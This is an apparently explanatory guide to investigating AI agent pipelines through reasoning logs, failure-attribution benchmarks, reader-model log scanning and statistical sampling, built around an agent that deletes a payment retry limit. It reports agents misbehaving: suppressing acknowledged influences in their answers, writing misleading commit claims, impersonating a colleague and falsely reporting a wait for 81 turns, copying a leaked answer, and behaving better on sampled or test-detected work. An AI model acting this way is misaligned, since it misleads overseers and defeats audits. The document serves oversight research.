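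A summary is weaker evidence than the reasoning itself. Anthropic has a different model summarise the reasoning. The company says the summaries preserve the key ideas, but customers can't check this because the original reasoning is encrypted. If the retry limit is missing from a summary, either the agent never wrote about it or the summarising model left it out.

Encryption also limits experiments. A customer has to return Anthropic's reasoning blocks unmodified while an agent is using tools, so an investigator can't cut or corrupt the reasoning to test whether it mattered. Seven recent Claude models also check whether anything earlier in the conversation has changed. If an investigator restores the missing retry line in an earlier message, the reasoning blocks after it fail the check and the request can return an error. A counterfactual replay may then have to leave out the agent's earlier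 reasoning, which makes it less like the original run.

A pipeline that uses a hosted model should at least request reasoning summaries and store them with the encrypted blocks and token counts, because nobody can request a summary later for a response that came without one. A company that needs the raw text can use an open-weight model. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the full reasoning of OpenAI's open-weight models, a feature its hosted models don't offer.

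### Commit messages and end-of-run reports

Most archives contain explanations that the agent wrote for other people, such as commit messages (the notes saved with a code change), pull request descriptions and reports at the end of a run. These are weaker evidence of why the agent acted than its written reasoning, because the agent wrote them after making its choice. At best they report its reasons accurately, and they may leave out more of them than the written reasoning does.

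Few if any published studies compare agents' reports with their logged actions. The nearest measurement comes from Young's experiment, where a keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Young concludes that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they show the user. The answers may also be shorter, with less room to mention the hint. Either way, someone who had only the answers would have missed most of the acknowledgements.

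The agent may no longer have its earlier reasoning when it writes a report. Older Claude models lose the reasoning from previous turns once the user sends a new message, and OpenAI's guide shows reasoning being dropped between turns too. If an engineer then asks why the limit is gone, the model writes a new explanation, just as it would months later. Newer Claude models keep earlier reasoning in context by default, but Anthropic warns that several of them might refuse to repeat it.

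A report is still useful as a list of claims to check. Suppose the commit message for the payment change was "Remove retry cap so payments survive outages. All tests pass. No effect on what customers pay." The code change confirms that the cap is gone, and the test report confirms that the tests passed. The payment provider's records contradict the claim about what customers pay. Only the stated purpose, surviving outages, can't be checked against a logged event, although it matches the plan.

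Some recent Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls, saying what they just found and what they will do next. Because the model writes these updates before it acts, they are better evidence of its intentions than a final report. By default, customers do not receive the updates, and when they do, they receive only summaries.

### Which claims need a second source

An agent's written reasoning can prove on its own what the agent wrote and when, if the pipeline stored it securely. Claims about what caused the agent's choice, or what happened outside the text, need separate evidence.

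| Claim about the payment change | Is the reasoning enough? | Second source |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stated this reason before it deleted the counter | Yes, if the archive has the raw text | None |
| The agent wrote about raising the limit to ten | Yes | None |
| The specification's limit was in its context | Only as a strong lead, since the agent could have read the number three in the code | The stored context |
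| The stated reason led to the deletion | No | Counterfactual replay |
| The sales manager's message had no influence, because the reasoning doesn't mention it | No | Replay with the message removed |
| The tests passed | No | The recorded exit status |
| Someone authorised the change | No | The approval record and the policy in force |

With only a summary, the claims in the first two rows need support as well, because another model chose the words.

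An investigator can act on a model's written reasoning before it proves anything. If the agent wrote, "The specification allows three retries, but I'll remove the limit anyway," the company should stop the agent from merging further payment changes that day and run the replay afterwards. Even if the reasoning looks harmless, the company still needs the other checks.

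## Tracing an outcome back to the step that caused it

Replay and written reasoning help once an investigator knows which decision to examine. Someone looking into the duplicate charges starts with customers' complaints and a run of perhaps 100 steps by several agents. The coding agent wrote the faulty code, but it may have followed a bad plan, and the agents that tested and reviewed the change could have stopped it. Researchers call the task of choosing between these explanations failure attribution. The investigator has to use the run's transcript and its bad outcome to identify the responsible agent and the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the outcome.

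### The earliest decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the task formally. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose an agent made a mistake at step t. Keep everything before step t, replace the mistake with a correct action, and let the later steps adjust. If τ′ is the corrected run, the mistake is a decisive error when

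Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

When a run contains several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues treat the earliest as the cause. The payment run might have included these steps.

| Step | Who acted | Logged action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Planning agent | Writes plan.md | A plan to make payment calls survive outages |
| 4 | Coding agent | Opens plan.md and spec-v7.md | The plan, and the limit of three retries |
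| 5 | Coding agent | Searches the code for "retry" | A list of files that includes payments.py |
| 7 | Pipeline | Compacts the context | A summary |
| 9 | Coding agent | Edits payments.py | Change 5c1, which deletes the retry counter |
| 11 | Testing agent | Tests change 5c1 | Report r77; all tests pass |
| 13 | Review agent | Reads change 5c1 and report r77 | "approve" |

Correcting step 9 would have prevented the charges. So would a test at step 11 that simulated a long outage, or a refusal at step 13. The errors at all three steps are decisive, and the one at step 9 is the earliest. If the compaction at step 7 dropped the retry limit, keeping the limit might also have prevented the deletion. But step 7 would not count as a decisive error, because the definition covers only agents' mistakes and the pipeline ran the compaction.

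The definition also depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later steps "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this rule makes almost any early mistake decisive, because a run whose later steps are all correct will usually succeed. People who label runs therefore have to judge which mistake mattered.

### Why the agent is easier to name than the step

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents cooperate to answer questions. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, or about 27 minutes per run, and at first were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the errors in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until it found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake.

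| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

These figures are averages over two types of system, and over cases with and without the right answer to the original question. The method that was best at identifying the agent did worse than guessing when it had to identify the step. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods identified the correct step close to 0% of the time.

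*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that one agent acts many times in a run, so a wrong step can still belong to the right agent. This explains part of the gap between agent-level and step-level accuracy. If the coding agent took 60 of 100 steps, including the decisive one, a step picked at random would belong to the right agent 60% of the time and be the right step 1% of the time.

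Reading the whole log helps identify the agent at fault, because an agent's poor work can show up throughout it, but finding the step at fault requires picking out one entry among many.

Errors also spread to later steps. Once the coding agent has deleted the counter, its later edits build on the deletion and look wrong too. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls this problem downstream contamination. A reader who blames one of those later edits identifies the right agent but the wrong step.

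Knowing which agent caused a failure may not help much in a software pipeline, since one coding agent often writes most of the program. Counting each agent's errors across many runs is more useful. All three methods correctly identified which agent made decisive errors most often in the one hand-built system in Who&When. A company could use such totals to decide which agent to improve, but not to explain a single incident.

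### Results on coding runs in 2026

*TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) introduces RootSE, a benchmark that is closer to a software pipeline. It contains 102 failed runs, averaging 51.7 steps, in which a single agent tried to fix or extend a real program. Two developers independently labelled the step that caused each failure and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). To check the labels, annotators corrected the labelled step in 30 runs and let the agent continue from there, and all 30 runs succeeded. Some might also have succeeded if the agent had tried again from the same point without the correction, so comparing them with uncorrected restarts would make this check stronger.

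Their diagnostic tool, TrajAudit, works in three stages.

1. A model reads the failed test and guesses which phase of the work went wrong.
2. A program hides tool output unless it contains a code change or a word such as "error" or "exception".
3. An investigating agent reads what remains, reopens hidden output if it needs to, and names a step with an explanation.

| Method and model | Exact step | Within three steps | Correct explanation |
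|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.5% | 52.0% | 42.4% |
| TRAIL, which lists all errors first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.4% | 50.0% | 40.6% |
| TrajAudit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.0% | 65.7% | 52.9% |
| TrajAudit, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.9% | 70.6% | 45.9% |

An investigator who reads the step that TrajAudit names, plus three on either side, reads seven steps instead of about 52 and finds the decisive one in roughly two runs out of three. Naming the right step doesn't guarantee the right explanation. Gemini found the right step more often than Claude but explained fewer failures correctly. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) cites a similar gap in diagnosing faults in online services, where 76.0% of agents named a correct root cause but only 61.5% followed a verified path from that cause to the symptom.

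The results may not carry over to defects found after release. Every RootSE run comes with exactly one failing test, and without the guess based on that test, TrajAudit's exact accuracy fell from 52.0% to 34.3%. In the payment run, all the tests passed, so an investigator would first have to write a test that reproduces the duplicate charges. RootSE also leaves out systems with several agents, so it doesn't test whether a tool can follow an error from a planner to a coder.

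Newer models alone still do not reliably find the step that caused an outcome. In *ReCast* (2026), three 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, found the right step in 11% to 32% of runs when prompted step by step on Who&When and a newer benchmark, TraceElephant.

Human labelling limits how large these benchmarks can be. *CatchBench* (2026) describes an alternative, Who&When Pro, in which researchers injected errors into 12,326 runs, so they know where each error is. However, injected errors may be easier to spot than the ones agents make themselves.

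A method can also score well because of where the errors occur in the log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always naming the last step is correct 96% of the time on one set of retail tasks, where many of the failures are omissions. Any method needs to beat simple rules like this one, which can be applied without reading the log.

### Upstream errors and visible symptoms

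Jarmak advises reviewers to record the first upstream failure that materially changed the run's chance of success, rather than count every later symptom. In her example, an agent makes a bad plan, edits the wrong module, runs a test from the wrong directory and misreads the result. If the plan sent all the later work to the wrong module, the run has four visible defects but one upstream failure. Counting all four would make long runs look worse only because the agent kept going.

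She checks whether the later failure could still have happened in the same way if the step had been correct and everything before it had stayed the same. If not, the step is a plausible cause. If so, the step is probably a symptom, or the record is too incomplete to tell.

The review agent's approval also passes this test, since a refusal would have stopped the charges. Jarmak therefore adds that a reviewer shares the blame only if its assigned duties included the check it failed to make. The merge policy didn't mention payment code, so it is unclear whether the review agent had that duty.

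The cause of a failure can also lie outside the agents. Jarmak describes a planner that picks an obsolete interface, a coding agent that implements the plan faithfully, and a verifier that reports the failure. The verifier only found the defect, so the planner at first seems to be at fault. But if the index of the company's code gave the planner outdated documentation, the fault may lie in the index.

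Errors often occur long before their symptoms appear. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude trace 95 failed runs, most of them from Who&When. The error typically entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap before the symptom was 67% of the run. In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs, Claude placed the origin before the step that human experts had labelled. These judgements are rough because a model made them, but an approach based on running agents also points to early errors. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), the decisive step in 47 coding runs came a median of 28% of the way through, and none of the runs failed only at the last step.

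*Failure as a Process* (2026) notes that agents correct some of their own mistakes, so an early error isn't necessarily the cause of a failure. Whether an error counts as the cause can also depend on what the agent would have done instead. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. They trace the failure to the decision to rename the account instead of searching the directory. The agent would probably have found the right person if it had searched, but if it had only left the account name alone, it might still have written to the wrong one.

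Sometimes no single step caused the failure. Two agents can make changes that are each valid but conflict when the pipeline merges them. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows a failure to be attributed to several steps, each with a reason and a better action.

A wrong final answer may not come from an agent. In 26 of the 58 runs from Who&When's hand-built system, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding program issued a final answer that no agent had written. Wang, Wen and colleagues found this with a simple text search, so the finding doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. A benchmark that requires the name of an agent can't record this kind of failure.

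### Rebuilding dependencies from a log

A log lists steps in order of time, so related steps may be far apart, with unrelated ones between them. *AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works out the connections afterwards and draws them as a graph. Each node is either a tool call or a file or value that a tool call uses or produces.

1. The program collects identifying strings, or keys, for each output, such as a file name, a storage number or a web address.
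2. If the arguments of a later call contain one of those keys, it links the output to that call.
3. It stores weaker matches, such as a shared search term or column name, as candidates.
4. A model may propose changes to the graph. The program accepts a change only if it refers to existing nodes, respects the order of events and fits the graph's format.

In symbols, the program adds an exact link from output e of step j to call c at step i if

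K(e) ∩ refs(c) ≠ ∅ and j < i

where K(e) is the set of keys for the output and refs(c) is the set of references in the call's arguments. The graph marks exact links, candidates and links refined by the model differently, so an auditor can set the weaker ones aside.

For the payment run, exact links would connect payments.py to the edit, change 5c1 to the tests and the review, and report r77 to the review. No exact link would connect spec-v7.md to the review, because the review agent never opened that file. An investigator could learn the same thing from the log, but only by noticing that one entry is missing among a hundred others. An investigator can also start from change 5c1 and follow the links backwards, ignoring steps that didn't feed into it. *FALAT* (2026) and *DeFA* (2026) both use dependencies to guide an automated search for the decisive step.

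Wu and colleagues demonstrate the graph on a physics calculation. Several independent quantities feed into one constant, which two later calculations use. Their system can also align several runs of the same task. In an analysis of genetic data, the best run took a direct path, while the lower-scoring ones made detours. Someone investigating a failed run could use this alignment to see where it departed from a successful one.

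The graph would not show whether the coding agent still had the retry limit in its context. In both history A and history B, the agent opened the specification at step 4 and made an edit at step 9 that didn't mention that file. The shared word "retry" might produce a candidate link, but it would do so in both. A missing link therefore doesn't rule out influence. If two steps write to report.json, the file name alone also doesn't show which version a later step read.

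The error rate of such graphs is unknown. Wu and colleagues say no benchmark with verified links exists. As a first step, they labelled 234 links in 10 logs by hand, and they call the early results promising but give no score. They also haven't tested the system on very long logs. For now, the graph is good for finding steps worth reading, but the lack of a link to a step isn't enough to rule that step out as a cause.

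### Why a person should sign the verdict

Jarmak distinguishes triage, which ranks steps for someone to examine, from a verdict on the cause. Automation can help with triage even if it is often wrong. A verdict determines which component gets repaired and sometimes who gets blamed, so she wants a named person to make it. She cites the 14.2% step accuracy on Who&When and a later method that reached 36.2%. TrajAudit does better on coding runs, but a company that acted on every answer would still examine or repair the wrong step almost half the time.

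Better tools would weaken that argument, but Jarmak also wants other people to be able to challenge the verdict. The signed record should state:

- the first upstream action and what it changed;
- how the error reached the later steps;
- the evidence and the other explanations considered;
- the reviewer's name and degree of confidence.

The record should keep the automated proposal separate from the signed conclusion. If the evidence fits several causes, the record should give the verdict as "unresolved" and name the observation that would have identified the cause. For the payment change, that observation might be the exact context at step 9.

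Human verdicts are also slow and fallible. The Who&When experts needed about 27 minutes per run, although most runs had no more than 10 steps, and they still had doubts. Jarmak suggests matching the effort to the consequences. A minor failure can keep a tentative automated label, but a person should decide when the failure affects repairs, published results or someone's responsibility. That person can first test the suspected step by rerunning it with the correction. This seems sensible, but it relies on recognising serious failures early, and the first report of a duplicate charge could look like a minor fault.

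### When the log is missing

Failure attribution requires a transcript, which is sometimes unavailable. Nian and colleagues point out that people copy agents' output into reports, emails and ticketing systems that strip the details of who wrote what, and that each company in a shared project may hold only part of the log.

*Auditable Agents* describes implicit execution tracing, which hides a record of which agent wrote a text in the text itself. While an agent writes, a secret key slightly changes the probabilities of its tokens. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each agent's key makes a different half of all tokens more likely, the agent might pick tokens from its half 60% of the time instead of 50%. In a passage of 400 tokens, about 240 would then match the writing agent's key, and about 200 would match any other key. Chance usually shifts such a count by about 10, so a gap of 40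 is strong evidence of which agent wrote the passage. In a passage of 20 tokens, the counts would be about 12 and 10, a difference that chance could easily produce.

An auditor who holds the registry of keys slides a window along the text, scores each part against the keys, and looks for places where the best-matching key changes. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. It also recovered most of the boundaries between passages and their order.

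When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, the method's agent-level accuracy was 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. A random choice among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. The other methods scored far below that range, so the measure probably requires more than naming one agent. Even so, the method's accuracy is too low to support a finding against a particular agent.

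The method also requires the pipeline to mark the text as the model writes it, but most companies that use a hosted model can't change how the provider's server picks tokens. Later edits by other agents or people may weaken the marks.

The marks identify the author of each passage, and the passages' positions give their order in the final text. They do not show which agents communicated, what information an agent had, which policy applied or whether anyone changed the records. An auditor might establish that the review agent wrote the paragraph approving the payment change, and that this paragraph comes after the coding agent's description of the change. The auditor would still need a log to find out whether the approval came before the merge and whether the review agent was authorized to give it.

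## Reading the archive with models and human samples

Failure attribution starts from a known failure. The online shop learned of the duplicate charges because customers complained, but an agent can loosen a permission check or drop a rule without anyone noticing for months. To find such changes, someone has to search records that nobody has complained about, and there may be far too many to read. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) cites tests in which agents used between 100 million and 1 billion tokens per task.

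A company can have a language model, called a reader model, read the archive and report what it finds. It can also have people read a sample. Either kind of reader has a detection rate, which is the share of real problems it finds in the material it reads. The company needs to know that rate before it can rely on a report of no problems.

### How a reader model works

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has built tools of this kind to catch agents cheating on its tests, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. Investigators of the 2026 agent incidents also used models to read logs. One such tool, the open-source Inspect Scout, comes from the UK AI Security Institute and the developer Meridian Labs. It could work on the payment run as follows.

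1. **Split.** The tool numbers the messages and divides the transcript into segments if it is too long for the model's context. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* explains that the numbering continues across segments, so M61 always means the same message.
2. **Question.** The reader model receives a segment and one question, such as "Did the agent remove or weaken a limit that the specification requires?" A rubric defines what counts as a yes.
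3. **Flag.** The model explains its assessment, then answers "yes" or "no" on the last line in a fixed format.
4. **Cite.** The explanation has to give the numbers of the messages it relies on, and the tool turns them into links.
5. **Confirm.** A person opens the cited messages and decides whether the flag is correct.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend citations because reader models sometimes describe things that aren't in the transcript. They also advise asking for the explanation before the verdict, and retesting the whole set-up whenever the model changes.

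A keyword search takes less compute than a reader model and works for fixed phrases such as "command not found". It works less well for behaviour that agents can describe in many ways. To find agents that had refused a task, Dubois and colleagues first searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases but missed clear refusals that used other words, so they switched to a reader model.

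Ordinary settings can cause the reader model to miss a violation. If the specification is in one segment and the deletion of the retry counter is in the next, neither segment contains the whole violation. The tool can avoid this by adding the relevant rules to every segment. According to Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, Scout also removes system messages by default, and many pipelines put an agent's standing instructions there. With that default, the reader model would check for violations without seeing those instructions.

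Dubois and colleagues also saw reader models continue the agent's task instead of assessing it. Text in a transcript can therefore steer the model reading it, and an agent's note that a change is "already approved" might do the same.

### How accurate reader models are

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that a pass or fail result can't show why an agent succeeded or failed. Their example is τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which agents act as airline customer-service staff. They used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether the agent or the task was at fault in failed runs, based on the run, the airline's policy and the answer key. They then checked every task by hand and found 25 of the 50 flawed. In one, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average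 share of tasks that an agent would solve on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The reader models found nearly all the flawed tasks, but GPT-5 also flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks, and Claude flagged 9.

Mohl and colleagues tested reader models on a wider range of agent tasks, including software repair. They looked for four flaws: the agent could access the answer, the agent could guess it, a tool was broken, or the task didn't specify the answer's format. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts, and people graded 742 for comparison. The table gives the results of both studies. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the model flagged.

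| Study | Reader model | Flaw | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of flags that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohl and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Access to the answer | 70% | 16% | 39% |
| Mohl and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Access to the answer | 42% | 5% | 62% |
| Mohl and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Guessable answer | 93% | 14% | 62% |
| Mohl and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Guessable answer | 44% | 6% | 69% |
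| Mohl and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Unclear format | 25% | 3% | 37% |
| Mohl and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Unclear format | 45% | 11% | 31% |
| Mohl and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Broken tool | 74% | 11% | 16% |
| Mohl and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Broken tool | 17% | 8% | 12% |
| Kirgis and colleagues | GPT-5 | Flawed task | 92% | 48% | 66% |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flawed task | 96% | 36% | 73% |

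Some of these figures are rough. For example, people confirmed only ten cases of broken tools, so GPT-5.4's true detection rate for that flaw could be from 42% to 100%. Mohl and colleagues also did not try to get the best performance out of the models. Newer models may do better, but a company would have to measure that on its own records.

The reader models found things that tests could not, because tests show only whether the code works. In one software task, an agent searched the project's history, found the fix that human programmers had later written, and copied it, including the comments. GPT-5.4 flagged the run and cited the command that had displayed the fix.

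Many false alarms came from missing context. One benchmark deliberately leaves software uninstalled because installing it is part of the task, and GPT-5.4 often flagged the resulting difficulties as broken tools. A company would need to tell its reader model which oddities in the pipeline are intentional.

Models can perform much better on a narrow, clearly defined question. Dubois and colleagues tested their refusal reader on 400 transcripts and report an F1 score of 0.998 out of 1. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. The paper names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in connection with this result, so it is unclear which model achieved it. Deciding whether an agent refused a task is also easier than deciding whether a code change broke an unwritten expectation.

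### Why most flags can be false

Suppose the shop's pipeline merges 10,000 changes in a year, and 50 of them are bad. A reader model flags 80% of the bad changes and 2% of the good ones. It catches 40 bad changes, misses the other ten, and flags 199 good ones, so only 17% of its flags are correct.

If π is the share of items that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

share of flags that are real = πd ÷ [πd + (1 − π)f]

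The share is low because there are 199 good changes for every bad one. Most shares in the two studies were higher, mainly because flaws were much more common in their material. If GPT-5 had the same rates on the shop's changes as on the airline tasks, it would flag 46 of the 50 bad changes and 4,776 good ones, so about 1% of the changes it flagged would be bad.

This may still be worthwhile. At the Who&When experts' pace of 27 minutes per run, checking the first model's 239 flags would take about 108 hours, checking GPT-5's 4,822 flags about 2,170 hours, and checking all 10,000 changes 4,500 hours. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that someone looking for rare, serious events, such as an agent deleting a database, should concentrate on avoiding misses, because people can sort out the false alarms. That advice works as long as enough people are available to check the flags.

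A company can reduce false alarms by requiring two models to agree, but it will miss more problems. When Mohl and colleagues were developing their reader to detect access to the answer, GPT-5.4 raised 18 false alarms and Claude raised 14. Averaging the two models' severity scores and rounding down left four. On the final test, this combination found 39% of the real cases, while counting a flag from either model found 75%.

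### Calibration against human labels

When a model checks another model's work, people in practice check the first model by labelling a sample and comparing their labels with its labels. Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that every checking model needs checking itself, without end. They reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than carrying out a long task, and that an imperfect reader still provides information that a pass or fail leaves out.

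The obvious measure, the percentage of items on which they agree, can be misleading. Jarmak gives an example with 100 items.

| | Person finds no problem | Person finds a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Model finds no problem** | 85 | 5 |
| **Model finds a problem** | 5 | 5 |

The model's labels match the person's on 90 of the 100 items, but the model found only five of the ten problems the person found. A program that always answered "no problem" would also match the person's labels on 90 items.

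Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two readers would reach by chance. Here each of them finds no problem in 90% of the items. If their answers were unrelated, they would both find no problem 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both find one 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, for an expected agreement of 82%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to 100% that they cover:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

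The program that never finds a problem gets a kappa of 0. But if both readers pass everything, the expected agreement is 100% and the formula divides zero by zero, so kappa is undefined, as Jarmak notes.

On the airline tasks, GPT-5 agreed with the manual review only 72% of the time, but its kappa was also 0.44. Half of those tasks were flawed, so the agreement expected by chance was only 50%. Kappa doesn't distinguish missed problems from false alarms, so a company should also record the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

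Measuring the detection rate requires a sample with enough real defects. In another of Jarmak's examples, 1,000 items include 950 routine ones, 30 borderline ones and 20 with defects. A sample of 100 in the same proportions contains two defects, so missing one lowers the measured detection rate from 100% to 50%. Drawing 40 of each kind from a larger pool gives a steadier estimate, but the results must then be reweighted by how common each kind is.

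Without that correction, a reader model can look far better than it is. Mohl and colleagues had people check a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the others. For unclear formats, the checked transcripts contained 20 real cases, of which GPT-5.4 had flagged 14, an apparent detection rate of 70%. But the six misses came from the unflagged transcripts, a smaller share of which had been checked, so each miss represented several more among the unchecked transcripts. After reweighting, the detection rate was 25%.

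The people who provide the labels should not know the model's answers, as Dubois and colleagues recommend. In the final test by Mohl and colleagues, the graders could see the models' output, which may have brought their labels closer to the models' answers and made the models look more accurate.

Human labels contain mistakes too. Mohl and colleagues' graders often reasonably disagreed about what counted as a violation, and they may have missed violations in long transcripts. Settling such disagreements by discussion gives the company a more consistent but still imperfect standard.

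*An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) carefully checked an agent's labels. People audited 293 randomly chosen records and found that 95.9% of the agent's labels were right, but that it had applied only 83.9% of the labels it should have. They also audited 35 records where the agent had low confidence, but the study left these out of the figures because they would have distorted the sample.

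### Whether models share blind spots

Using a second model helps less if both models make the same mistakes. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both flagged seven of the 25 airline tasks labeled sound. If their false alarms had been unrelated, they would have had about four in common, and seven or more only about 3% of the time. But the labels could be wrong for some of the seven, since a separate manual review by Amazon researchers had also flagged three of them.

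Mohl and colleagues found that a second reading by the same model adds less information than a reading by a different model. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Two runs of GPT-5.4 on the same transcripts scored 0.74. Agreement with people was 0.50 for GPT-5.4 and 0.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the two models agreed with each other only about as well. On one set of customer-service conversations, GPT-5.4 mistook a customer's ordinary replies for leaked answers, and Claude did not.

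A reader model might also be more lenient towards code written by models from its own family. Dubois and colleagues warn that models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models, citing four studies from 2024 and 2025, including Goel and colleagues' *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. The size of the effect varies between datasets, so they advise measuring it each time. The warning justifies testing for the bias in code, but it doesn't establish how many more faults a Claude reader would miss in Claude's code than in GPT's.

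A company could test whether models miss more faults in their own family's code by giving readers from two model families the same faulty changes, half written by each family. Suppose a Claude reader misses 30% of the faults in Claude's code and 10% of those in GPT's. Claude's faults might be harder to spot, but that explanation is less likely if a GPT reader misses 20% of both. In that case, the company should not rely on Claude alone to read Claude's code.

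### How many clean records are enough

People can read only a small part of the archive, but a random sample can still limit how common problems are likely to be. Suppose a share p of all changes is bad. A randomly chosen change is good with probability 1 − p, and n randomly chosen changes are all good with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% sure that the problem rate is below p, the company needs a sample large enough that a result with no problems would occur at most 5% of the time if the rate were p:

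(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 1%, the answer is 299 changes, and for 0.1% it is 2,995. A quick approximation is three divided by p.

This calculation assumes that readers notice every problem. If they notice only a share d, p × d replaces p in the formula, because that is the chance that a randomly chosen change is both bad and recognised as bad. If d is 60%, ruling out a 1% rate of bad changes takes 498 changes in which readers find no problem, instead of 299.

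| Problem rate to rule out | Readers find every problem | Readers find 80% | Readers find 60% | Readers find 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 99 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 498 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 4,992 | 5,990 |

Mohl and colleagues used the same reasoning to plan their study. To rule out a violation rate of 5%, they aimed for about 75 transcripts with human graders, assuming that people find 80% of violations, and about 120 with a model that finds half.

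The formula applies only if the readers find no problems in the sample. If they find one, they need 473 changes instead of 299 to rule out a rate of 1%, even if they never miss a problem. The company should also set the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps reading until the result looks good can no longer claim 95% confidence.

A sample with no bad changes may also prove less than people expect. If 50 of the shop's 10,000 changes are bad, a random sample of 299 will contain none of them about 22% of the time. Finding none in a sample of that size rules out a rate of 1%, or 100 bad changes, with about 95% confidence, but it doesn't rule out 50.

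### Random and risk-weighted samples

A risk-weighted sample includes more of the changes that could do serious damage. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 changes affect payments or permissions, and 30 of the 50 bad changes are among them. If the company has time to read 300 changes, a random sample would contain one or two bad ones on average. A sample of 200 sensitive changes and 100 others would contain about 12 on average.

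The second sample contains more bad changes, but its raw rate of 12 in 300, or 4%, is eight times the true rate. To correct for this, the company counts each sampled sensitive change as 2.5 changes (500 ÷ 200) and each of the others as 95 (9,500 ÷ 100). The 12 bad changes then give an estimate of 30 in the sensitive code.

The sample provides little information about the other changes. Even if all 100 sampled from that group are clean, the group's problem rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 280 bad changes. People can also misjudge which changes are risky, since a change to an apparently harmless logging function might expose customers' passwords. A sample therefore needs enough randomly chosen changes to test the assumption that the rest are safe.

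The company can also use a reader model's flags to weight the sample. People could review all 239 flagged changes and a random sample of 299 from the other 9,761. If all 299 are clean, and the reviewers would have noticed any problem, the company can be 95% sure that the model missed fewer than about 98 bad changes (in the example, it missed ten).

Other fields have long used sampling to check large sets of records. Financial auditors examine a sample of a company's transactions, and one common method gives every dollar the same chance of selection, so a $10,000 payment is 100 times as likely to be picked as a $100 one. In a risk-limiting election audit, officials compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the reported result until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. The comparison has limits because whether an agent's design choice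 was bad is often a matter of judgement, while an auditor can usually check an amount against an invoice and an election official has the ballot.

### Why the pipeline must not know what people will read

A sample represents the rest of the archive only if the pipeline treats the sampled changes like any others. If the pipeline can detect which 5% of changes people will read and does better work on them, a clean sample is not evidence that the other 95% are clean.

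Suppose a team adjusts its prompts each month to reduce the number of problems that reviewers find, and reviewers always read Tuesday's changes. Over time, the team may end up with settings that work well for the kind of job that runs on Tuesdays, even if no agent intends to deceive anyone.

Information about a check can also leak by accident. Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in AgentHarm, a set of tests for harmful behaviour, included a file path containing the word "benchmark". Agents that triggered an error could have worked out that they were being tested, and researchers discovered the leak only later.

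The safest method is to draw the sample after the pipeline has finished and can no longer change the records. The company first sends the latest hash of its records to an outside log, then draws random numbers to choose which changes to sample. Similarly, after counties submit their vote records, Colorado election officials roll ten-sided dice in public to start the random selection.
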